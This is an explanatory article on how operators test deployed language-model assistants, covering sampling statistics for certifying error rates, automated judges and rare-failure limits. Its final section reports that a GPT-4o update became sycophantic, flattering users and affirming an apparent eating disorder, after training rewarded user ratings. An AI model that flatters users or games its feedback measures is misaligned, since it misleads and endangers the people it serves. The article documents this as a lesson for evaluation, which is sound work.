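# What ongoing evaluation of deployed language-model systems is for: detecting failures or certifying quality

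## What is ongoing evaluation for, and how do its two aims differ?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Companies and public bodies build these models into products such as customer-service assistants, search tools and coding agents. The deployed system that a user interacts with consists of the model, the prompts (standing instructions that the operator writes), the documents the model retrieves, the tools it can operate, the filters around it and the software that serves it.

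Ongoing evaluation means any repeated measurement of a deployed system's behaviour, including the monitoring of live use. Operators do it for two main reasons. The first is failure detection, which means finding failures, explaining their causes and getting them fixed. A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement or that a qualified reviewer judges unacceptable. The second is certification, which means supporting a claim that the system meets a stated standard, so that other people can rely on that claim. Certification in this sense need not involve a formal certificate.

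Evaluating the model alone can mislead for either purpose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites two trials in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance, although GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The second trial used the same cases and scoring, but doctor and model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The model was the same in both trials, so a hospital that tested only GPT-4 by itself could not have known which result to expect.

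Developers test their systems before release, mostly under controlled conditions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why this is not enough. The same input can produce different outputs, and a test environment leaves out much of the variety of real use. Systems also keep changing after release, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that changes to models, data pipelines and connected applications can interact unexpectedly.

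After an evaluation produces a finding, somebody has to decide what to do about it, such as rewrite a prompt, switch off a feature, open the service to more customers, or sign a statement for a regulator. That decision also depends on things the evaluation does not provide, such as how much harm the operator will tolerate and what the alternatives cost. Operators can collect findings with no decision in mind. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly.

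### Two questions about a bank assistant

A hypothetical bank has an assistant that handles 50,000 customer conversations a week. The bank's standard (a requirement with a measure, a threshold and a stated range of use) is that at most 1% of conversations may contain a serious error, such as a wrong fee or a payment to the wrong account. That allows up to 500 bad conversations a week. The bank's staff can ask what is going wrong and why, and they can also ask whether the serious-error rate is at most 1%.

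To answer the first question, the staff would read a targeted sample, which is a set of cases chosen because they are likely to contain failures. Suppose they pull 200 conversations that ended in a complaint and find serious errors in 60. The transcripts might show that the assistant retrieves last year's fee schedule whenever a customer mentions a student account. Engineers can replace the document and keep some of the 60 as regression tests, which they rerun after each change to check that the fault has not come back. But the bank learns almost nothing about its 1% from this sample. It knows that at least 60 of the week's 50,000 conversations, or 0.12%, contained serious errors, but nobody read the other 49,800, which could contain none or thousands.

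Answering the second question requires a random sample, in which cases are drawn from actual use with known probabilities so that staff can estimate rates. Such a sample follows the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use. Human reviewers or an automated judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) might grade the cases. If the graders find 4 serious errors in 1,000 random conversations, the best estimate of the rate is 0.4%, though the bank must allow for sampling error.

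Those 4 transcripts are of little use for diagnosis, since the failures in them may have four unrelated causes. Rare faults are harder still, because a random sample usually misses them. If 10 joint-account holders a week got wrong advice about closing their accounts, a weekly random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain none of those cases about four weeks in five. The detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alarm or report that reveals it, would average more than five weeks even if reviewers recognised the fault from a single case. During that time the bank could truthfully report that it met its standard, because 10 conversations are only 0.02% of the weekly total.

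The choices that follow from each question look like this:

| | What is going wrong, and why? | Is the serious-error rate at most 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A single failure and its cause | The rate over all conversations in a stated period |
| Choice of cases | Targeted sample: complaints, new features, odd tool use | Random sample of actual use |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the cause is clear and the fix works, or when further cases teach nothing new | Stop at a sample size, or by a rule, fixed beforehand |
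| Audience | Engineers and product staff | People who must rely on the claim: senior managers, customers, a regulator |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Customers go on meeting a fault that the team missed or misdiagnosed | Others rely on a system that falls short, or the bank withdraws a sound one |

The stopping rule is probably the least obvious of these. An engineer looking for causes can follow a hunch, drop it and start again, losing only time. Someone testing the 1% doesn't have that freedom, because if the bank keeps sampling until the figure looks good, it may pass by luck. Errors also affect different people. A false lead in failure detection wastes an engineer's morning, whereas a false pass in certification misleads people who usually can't check the claim.

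Some recent work addresses only the first question. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026), which covers assistants that serve the public in three languages, examines whether the people and software around an assistant can keep finding, reviewing and repairing its failures. It does not address which model is generally stronger.

### Where the distinction comes from

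Software engineers make a similar distinction between debug testing and operational testing, but its best-known names, formative and summative evaluation, come from education. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that evaluation does more good by improving a course still in development than by appraising a product already on the market. Michael Scriven replied in a 1967 essay, later published in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972). He separated the goal of an evaluation, which is to establish how good something is, from the roles the answer can play. In the formative role, the institution developing the course uses the results internally to improve it. In the summative role, the results go to outsiders, such as school officials deciding whether the finished course is enough better than its rivals to justify the expense.

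Scriven thought that projects needed both formative and summative evaluation, and he had a counterexample to Cronbach's ranking. Some successful primary-school books of the late 1950s were racist, and it took a negative summative evaluation to get them out of schools. It is not obvious that helpful advice to the developers would have done that. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats an analogy from another evaluator, Bob Stake, who compared formative evaluation to the cook tasting the soup and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it.

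Clinton and Hattie stress that no test is inherently formative or summative, since people can interpret any test in either way. They also reject the idea that formative work can be done less carefully, because a careless diagnosis leads to the wrong repair.

The second of these points applies fully to the bank, but the first applies only in part. A teacher can give a class of thirty the same test and read all thirty papers for either grades or misunderstandings. The bank's reviewers cannot read 50,000 conversations a week, so somebody has to choose a sample, and that choice will suit one use better than the other. Scriven's timing also fits less well. He placed formative evaluation during development and summative evaluation at or near its end, but development of the bank's assistant has no end, since its prompts and documents may change every week. The bank can still learn from him to ask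 who will receive a result and what they will do with it.

Where Scriven had two roles for evaluation, *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement* (Solberg, Mosser and McDonald, 1997) distinguishes three purposes of measurement in health care: improvement, accountability and research. The paper draws on work with clinicians in Minnesota at a time when demands for public accountability had made many doctors uneasy about any measurement. A team that wants to improve a process needs measurements when it picks a problem, when it records the starting point and after it introduces the new process. Accountability data cover results that matter to outside parties, such as complication rates or costs, but seldom show what caused those results or how to improve them. Research methods appeal to doctors as scientists, but Solberg and colleagues found them typically too slow, expensive and elaborate for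 improving the work of a single clinic.

They also warned that mixing the purposes could be counterproductive. Lloyd (2010) quotes the warning in *Helping Leaders Blink Correctly* and reprints a comparison from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit. According to the comparison, measurement for accountability should use all the available relevant data, adjust to reduce bias, and be open to public review. Measurement for improvement should use "just enough" data in small successive samples, which only the people doing the improving will use, and can accept consistent bias.

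The bank can tolerate a constant bias when it is checking whether a repair worked. If staff read complaint conversations every week, the share with serious errors will overstate the rate for the whole service. A drop from 30% to 10% after a repair is still informative, provided that customers complain about the same things as before. But a constant bias would invalidate the claim about 1%, because that threshold is an absolute number.

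The bank's kind of certification combines elements of two of the three purposes. It has the same audience as accountability, but its method is closer to research, with a hypothesis (the rate is at most 1%) and a sample planned in advance, since nobody can review every conversation by hand. The complaint about slowness and expense therefore probably applies to it as well.

The health-care version is still in use. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Measurement for improvement* (2022) teaches the three purposes to hospital staff because the reason for measuring influences what data they need and how often. Toulany and Shojania (2025), in their own *Measurement for Improvement*, make the choice between accountability and improvement the first step in planning any measurement. Their example applies directly to chat assistants. A clinic with few complaints may be giving excellent care, or its patients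 may not feel able to speak up, or nobody may have told them how to complain. The bank can use complaints to decide where to look for failures, but a low count is weak evidence of quality.

*Why Measure Performance?* (Behn, 2003) lists eight purposes for which managers of public agencies measure performance: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. Each purpose involves a different question and needs its own kind of measure, and a measure that suits one "may be completely useless for another". To evaluate, in Behn's sense, managers ask how well the agency is performing, which requires data on outcomes and a standard to compare them with. To learn, they ask why something is or is not working, which requires data broken down finely enough to show where results depart from what was expected. An error rate of 0.4% is a measure for evaluation. To learn anything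 from it, the bank would have to split the errors by product, type of customer and prompt version, but 4 errors are too few to split very far.

Behn holds that improvement is the only real purpose and that the other seven are means to it, which would make certification an indirect form of failure detection. But he is explicitly writing only about the people who manage an agency. A regulator, or a customer deciding whether to trust the assistant with a mortgage question, isn't involved in improving it and only wants to know whether it is good enough.

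### The purposes that NIST recorded

Rao and colleagues at NIST give the fullest recent account of what people who work on deployed AI systems think monitoring is for. They define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system that is at least partly in operation. They began with a review of 23 papers, which later grew to 87, and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for experts from federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for the NIST AI Consortium. The report puts attendance at over 250, although the figures it lists for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody had recorded the sessions. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find unclear, but only weak evidence of how common any practice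 is.

Rao and colleagues name three purposes for measurement after release: validating that a system is operating reliably and as expected in real-world use, tracking unforeseen outputs, and identifying unexpected consequences of putting the system into new or changing settings. Unforeseen outputs may arise because the model's answers vary or because the inputs shift. Rao and colleagues do not divide these purposes into certification and failure detection, but the first is close to certification because it checks the system against an expectation. The other two are close to failure detection because they involve looking for outputs and consequences that nobody foresaw, and so nobody has written a threshold for them.

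Even validation cannot certify quality until someone defines "as expected". Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review or correction. The report lists both as gaps, and the bank's 1% is the kind of figure participants found missing.

The report also sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. These categories describe what an operator monitors but not why. A count of conversations in which the assistant revealed another customer's balance belongs under security whether the bank wants to stop the leaks or show that they are rare. A compliance team may well spend its time looking for breaches to fix, even though compliance monitoring sounds like certification.

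Rao and colleagues list the purpose of monitoring among their report's open questions, along with responsibility, scope, timing and method. Participants asked what role monitoring plays in the wider management of AI risk and how to make its outputs more useful. The report also records, but does not answer, one participant's question: "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?"

Two papers use "auditing" differently. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), monitors run continuously and detect violations immediately, while auditing is mainly retrospective. It is a systematic and possibly independent examination of a system's past behaviour against prescribed properties. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) calls for "ongoing auditing" during development and deployment, in which researchers, organisations and regulators would monitor behaviour and intervene when necessary.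 The first usage is tidier, but it separates monitoring from auditing by timing, and perhaps by who does the work, and neither determines whether the purpose is to detect failures or certify quality. The bank's auditors could review March's transcripts to find out why refunds went wrong, and its live monitor could draw the random sample needed to support a claim about the error rate.

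## How much evidence does it take to show that a system meets a standard?

The bank has to decide exactly what it is claiming before it can work out how many conversations its reviewers must read. Nobody can calculate a sample size for "the assistant is reliable", because no particular number of errors would contradict that claim.

### The parts of a claim

Software engineers had worked out most of what such a claim needs by the 1980s. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) wanted testers to settle three things before they began: which failures count, the operational profile, and the failure rate the buyer will accept at a given level of confidence. A claim about a language-model system must also state the version and period, because the operator can change the system in an afternoon. The bank's claim might read: "In the first week of June, version 41 of the assistant,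 as used by personal customers in the mobile app, made a serious error in at most 1% of conversations (95% confidence)." A written guide would define a serious error for the reviewers.

"Version 41" has to mean the whole deployed system, since a new prompt can change the error rate as much as a new model can. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) similarly derives statistical guarantees for automated judges that hold only while the judged model, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of inputs stay fixed. For safety-critical software, Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, describe a stricter routine in which testing restarts from scratch after any fix, because nobody can be confident that an individual fix made the program more reliable.

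The range of use matters because an overall rate can hide large differences between users. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the reliability of the same software varies considerably between users, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the point to language models. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's weekly conversations are in Polish and 20% of them contain a serious error. Those 200 conversations are only 0.4% of the total, so the assistant could still meet its standard overall. To make the same claim for Polish speakers, the bank would need a separate sample of their conversations, as large as the first.

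The definition of failure also determines the unit in which failures are counted. Littlewood and Strigini list measures such as failures per hour, the probability of failure each time someone uses the system, and the chance of completing a whole mission without failure. An error rate of 0.5% per conversation meets the bank's standard. But if errors are independent, a customer who has 20 conversations a year has a 1 − 0.995^20 chance, or about 9.5%, of encountering at least one serious error.

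The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the bank applied the procedure to many systems that breach the standard, at most 5% of them would pass. The probability that this assistant meets the standard also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

### When reviewers find no failures

Suppose that the assistant makes a serious error in a share p of conversations. One random conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The bank wants n to be large enough that a system right at the limit would come through clean only 5% of the time:

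(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this gives 298.1, so the bank needs 299 clean conversations to support "at most 1%" with 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate above 1% would pass even less often. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n clean cases support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

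The number of conversations needed depends heavily on the failure threshold and hardly at all on the size of the service. Even a bank with five million conversations a week would need only 299 without a failure to support a claim of "at most 1%" with 95% confidence, because the formula treats them as draws from an unlimited stream. At the same confidence, a claim of "at most 0.01%" takes 29,956. Raising the confidence to 99% at the 1% threshold takes only 459.

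Published safety tests are often too small to rule out the failure rates they are meant to exclude. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how likely a model is to pass standard collections of harmful requests, which testers use to see whether it will comply. A model that complies with 1 request in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of refusing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT and a 59.4% chance of refusing all 520 in AdvBench. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest collection in the review has 2,100. If a model refuses all 2,100, the result still supports an upper limit of 0.14% on its compliance rate, but only for requests like the ones in the collection.

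### What a strict test costs the bank

The 299-case test protects people who rely on the claim, but it often fails systems that meet the standard. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the standard allows, passes with probability 0.995^299, or about 22%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true error rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the standard allows.

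The bank can get a fairer test by reading more conversations and tolerating a few failures. If it allows one, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The same method gives the other rows below. In each row, a system that fails 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

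| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | 99.8% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The sample described earlier, with 4 serious errors in 1,000 random conversations, therefore passes, provided that the bank chose the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance. Its exact 95% upper limit is about 0.91%. The right row depends on the assistant's likely error rate. A bank that expects a true rate near 0.1% needs only a few hundred conversations, but one that expects 0.5% should plan for nearly 2,000, or accept that a sound system will often fail the test.

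### When the same customers appear repeatedly

These figures assume that the conversations are independent. A simple random sample of 299 from one week's 50,000 conversations comes close, because it seldom picks the same customer twice. But the bank may find it easier to pick customers at random and read all their conversations. A customer with an unusual mortgage may get the same wrong answer every time, so their fifth conversation adds less information than their first.

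Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per customer and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same customer, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five conversations per customer and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The bank's 299 conversations provide about as much evidence as 166 independent ones, so finding no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most 1.8%. To lower that limit to 1% again, reviewers would have to read about 540 conversations. If r were 1, the 299 conversations would count as just 60, one per customer, and the limit would rise to 4.9%.

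Reviewers who find no failures cannot estimate r from that sample, so the bank has to take it from earlier data or assume a cautious value. Failures can also be correlated across customers, because a single outdated document can produce wrong answers for hundreds of unrelated people on the same day. This would not undermine a claim about the week the bank randomly sampled, but the bank should not assume that a week with few failures represents the rest of the quarter.

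### When the bank tests again and again

Suppose the assistant's true rate is just over 1%, and the bank runs the 299-case test every week until the assistant passes. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass within 12 weeks is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, and within a year it reaches 93%.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a single test. A bank that finds one error in its first 299 conversations may read on to 473 and use the second row of the table, which allows one error. Each row is valid on its own, but a system with a 1% error rate then has two chances to pass, and the probability of a false pass rises from 5% to 7.6%. A second extension, to 628 conversations, raises it to 9.3%.

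Sequential methods let the tester check results as they arrive without this inflation. In an older example, Musa and Ackerman described a chart on which a software buyer plots each failure against running time, then accepts the software, rejects it or continues testing according to where the point falls. In their example, the buyer continues testing after failures at 8 and 16 hours of processor time, and accepts the software when the third failure comes at 62 hours.

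Much of the current work uses testing by betting, which *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains as follows. The tester starts with a notional wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis being tested, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however the tester decides when to stop.

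The bank is trying to reject the hypothesis that the error rate is 1% or more. If it stakes its whole wealth each time, every clean conversation multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, and a single failure reduces it to zero. The wealth reaches 20 after 299 clean conversations, so the ordinary zero-failure test is equivalent to staking everything on each conversation. If the bank stakes half its wealth instead, a clean conversation multiplies the wealth by about 1.005 and a failure halves it. Passing now takes 595 conversations if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 138 more. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass after about 1,940 conversations on average. That is as many as the last row of the table requires, but the bank may check its score after every conversation, and a run of failures delays a pass without ruling it out.

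*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds a related tool, the confidence sequence, which is a running interval that stays valid whenever the tester stops. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) examines how much extra evidence this flexibility requires. Its method checks how often an update changes a system's behaviour outside the area the operator meant to change. The operator can measure this without human grading by running the old and new versions on the same traffic. Part of the extra evidence is needed to adapt to an unknown rate rather than to allow flexible stopping, and an operator who fixes the tolerance in advance can avoid most of that part. This is another reason for the bank to write down its 1% tolerance before testing.

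A betting test still requires the system to stay the same while the evidence accumulates. If the bank releases a new version every week and wants to certify each one, it makes 52 claims a year. To keep the chance of any false pass in the year below 5%, it could divide that 5% among the 52 claims. Each version would then need 692 clean conversations instead of 299.

### When an automated judge does the grading

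Human grading is expensive, so the bank may want to use an automated judge. Suppose the judge flags 90% of conversations that contain serious errors (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of those that don't (its specificity). If the true error rate is 1%, 500 of the week's 50,000 conversations contain serious errors, and the judge flags 450 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 49,500, which is 1,485. In total it flags 1,935 conversations, or 3.9% of the week's conversations, and only 23% of those flagged contain serious errors.

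This judge is useful for triage. Reviewers who read 200 flagged conversations would find about 46 serious errors, compared with about 2 in 200 random conversations. But the bank cannot use the raw 3.9% to certify the assistant, because the judge would flag 3% of conversations even from a flawless assistant, which is three times the limit. A more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.9%, would flag only 0.85% of conversations from an assistant whose true error rate was 1.5%, so the bank would pass a system that breached its standard.

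The correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let t be the judge's sensitivity and u its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The flagged share f is made up of real failures that the judge catches and sound conversations that it flags by mistake:

f = tp + u(1 − p), so p = (f − u) / (t − u)

With the bank's figures, the formula gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to language-model judges. They estimate t and u from a calibration set graded by both humans and the judge, and derive a confidence interval that accounts for the set's limited size. The share of failures in the calibration set need not match the share in live use, so the bank could add known failures to it. But the judge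 must detect failures at the same rate in the calibration set as in live use. Failures that customers complained about may be unusually easy to spot, in which case the bank would overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

At a 1% threshold, the corrected figure is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the bank believed this rate was 2.5% instead of 3%, the same 3.9% of flags would give an estimated error rate of 1.6%. If it believed the rate was 3.5%, the estimate would be 0.4%. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, humans would have to grade about 4,500 sound conversations, which is far more work for them than testing the assistant directly.

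*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a certification test. The procedure converts the limit on failures into a limit on the share of conversations the judge flags (3.87% for the bank), then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the bank calibrates its judge on 1,000 sound conversations and 100 known failures, then has it grade all 50,000 conversations. The flagged share would have to fall below about 2.98%, but false alarms alone come to 3%, so a flawless assistant would fail about half the time. If the reviewers instead read 1,000 random conversations and allowed up to 4 failures, a flawless assistant would always pass.

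Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their method beats human grading alone. To meet it for an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%. In their experiments with toxicity classifiers and a small chat model, good judges produced large gains, but one of their worked examples sets the permitted failure rate at 25%, where false alarms matter far less than at 1%.

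Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the variance of the two estimates. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad cases must be right just over 99% of the time to beat human grading when the system's failure rate is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

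The bank can still use its judge to reduce the number of human labels it needs if humans grade a random subset and the judge grades everything. In this approach, called prediction-powered inference, the bank adjusts the judge's overall average by the average difference between human and judge grades on the subset. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Dorner and others that such a correction saves at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades. That limit applies to the bank's judge, which is right about 97% of the time, while the assistant is right 99% of the time. With the best possible weighting of the judge's grades, the bank saves only about 20% of the human labels at a 1% error rate.

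Zhou and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of choosing which cases humans should label. It concentrates on cases where the judge is unsure. If reviewers rarely check the cases where the judge is confident, a single confident mistake would move the estimate enormously, so a valid sequential test has to use small bets in case reviewers find one. In their experiments, the usual method needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their method sets a minimum checking rate for each case, in proportion to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

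A judge's calibration can also become invalid when the model it evaluates changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of reusing one model's calibration for another. He summarises judge quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Reusing a calibration can even reverse a comparison, so that the better model appears worse with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model. The bank's judge has a high J of 0.87, but that is not enough when failures are this rare.

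*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate, and one version of its method lets those rates vary between kinds of output. That could help if the judge is good at checking fees but poor at checking mortgage advice, though each kind would need its own evidence.

Human reviewers are imperfect judges too. Bertolino and Strigini point out that how much reliability a tester can infer from clean results depends on what share of failures the checker would have caught. If the bank's reviewers notice 90% of serious errors, 299 clean conversations support only a claim that the serious-error rate is at most 1.1%, and the bank needs 332 clean conversations to support its original claim.

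### Why testing alone cannot rule out very rare failures

The rule of three requires impractically large samples for failures that nobody can tolerate even once. To show that at most one conversation in a million sends money to the wrong account, the bank would need about three million conversations without that error. That is 60 weeks of its entire traffic, and the bank would have to read every conversation and leave the assistant unchanged throughout.

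Decades ago, aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate this, though they did not think the number absurd, because it implies about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They showed that after a period without failures, an observer with no other information should give even odds that the system will run equally long again before failing. That observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe from the start that the system will run that long.

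Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

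Computers have since become much faster, so testers can simulate far more use. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had moved the limits, and said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. But they argued that easier simulation shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test set-up and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. If the bank had a language model play three million customers, it would need to show that the imitation customers behave like real ones, and that its judge's error rate is tiny compared with one in a million. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

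Evidence other than testing can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs. But if analysis can prove the program correct on all but a share w of its inputs, testers need to sample only that share, and the sample shrinks by a factor of 1/w. Suppose the bank wants to show that at most 0.01% of conversations lead to a wrong payment, and its software makes payments impossible in all but 5% of conversations. It then needs 1,497 clean conversations from that 5%, instead of 29,956 from all conversations. This only works for failures that ordinary software can block, which excludes bad mortgage advice.

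Other recent methods save effort by using knowledge of where failures occur. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that language models' failures cluster in systematic patterns, and samples more heavily where they are common. The tester must know the selection probabilities to estimate the overall failure rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) tests agents that would have to pass several milestones before causing harm, starting them from prepared intermediate states. Its conclusions rest on an assumption it does not test, which can fail if the prepared states differ from those the agent reaches in real use, or if repeated attempts share a hidden cause.

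In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet appeared. A prompt can produce a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts, so they estimate that probability for each prompt in a test set, even if every observed answer was harmless. They then fit a line to how the risk grows across the ten most dangerous prompts and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

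The method's forecasts are accurate enough for a developer to decide which weaknesses to repair before release. But a certifier needs an upper limit that is seldom exceeded, and the forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use.

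## Why can a system that passed its tests still fall short in use?

A test result describes only the cases that reviewers graded, but the bank wants to apply it to other cases too. Before a release, there are no live conversations with the new version to sample, so staff have to test it on prepared cases. After the release, they will still rely on June's result in July.

Both steps depend on five assumptions: that the test cases resemble actual use, that the measure captures what matters, that the system stays the same, that its users and surroundings stay the same, and that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. If one of these is false, a larger sample only gives the bank a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

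### Do the test cases resemble actual use?

Test writers usually choose cases that they can collect and grade easily, and real work is often messier. Rao and colleagues note that benchmarks, the most common tests of AI models, do not currently measure some situations that arise once a company embeds a model in a larger workflow. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test meant to be closer to real work, with coding tasks from company software that is not on the public internet. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, ranked first but resolved only 38.8% of the tasks. There were just ten tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about company software in general.

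A test can also mislead when every case is realistic but the proportions are wrong. Suppose the bank tests version 42 of its assistant on 2,000 conversations that match the spring's traffic. Reviewers find 3 serious errors in 1,800 everyday conversations (0.17%) and 8 in 200 about mortgages (4%). The overall error rate is 11 in 2,000, or 0.55%, and the version passes. Then interest rates fall, and the share of conversations about mortgages rises from 10% to 25%. The expected error rate becomes 0.75 × 0.17% + 0.25 × 4%, or about 1.1%, so the assistant breaches its standard although it is no worse at either kind of conversation.

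This calculation is also the easiest way to correct an old result, because the bank can weight each topic's error rate by its current share of traffic without grading anything new. But the mortgage error rate is based on only 8 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%. The overall rate could therefore plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.1%, and the bank would have to grade more mortgage conversations to narrow that range.

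Reweighting also assumes that the new mortgage questions are no harder than the old ones, which may be false if many now come from first-time buyers. It cannot help with a topic the test left out, because that topic has no error rate to reweight. The bank must then collect new cases or narrow its claim to the topics it tested.

### Does the measure capture what matters?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, as copied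 on the online reference site Longterm Wiki.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three kinds of evidence that the company had about the update's general behaviour before launch. The offline tests, which used prepared cases to check mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who had talked with the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

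OpenAI had no launch test that tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the new version because users had responded well to it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

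A larger A/B test of the GPT-4o update would probably not have helped. The test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. But the update had also added those ratings as a reward in training, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. Training had therefore pushed the model to score well on one of the measures OpenAI then used to judge it. More users would have given stronger evidence that people liked the update, which may well have been true. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises a reckless plan, then regret the plan a month later.

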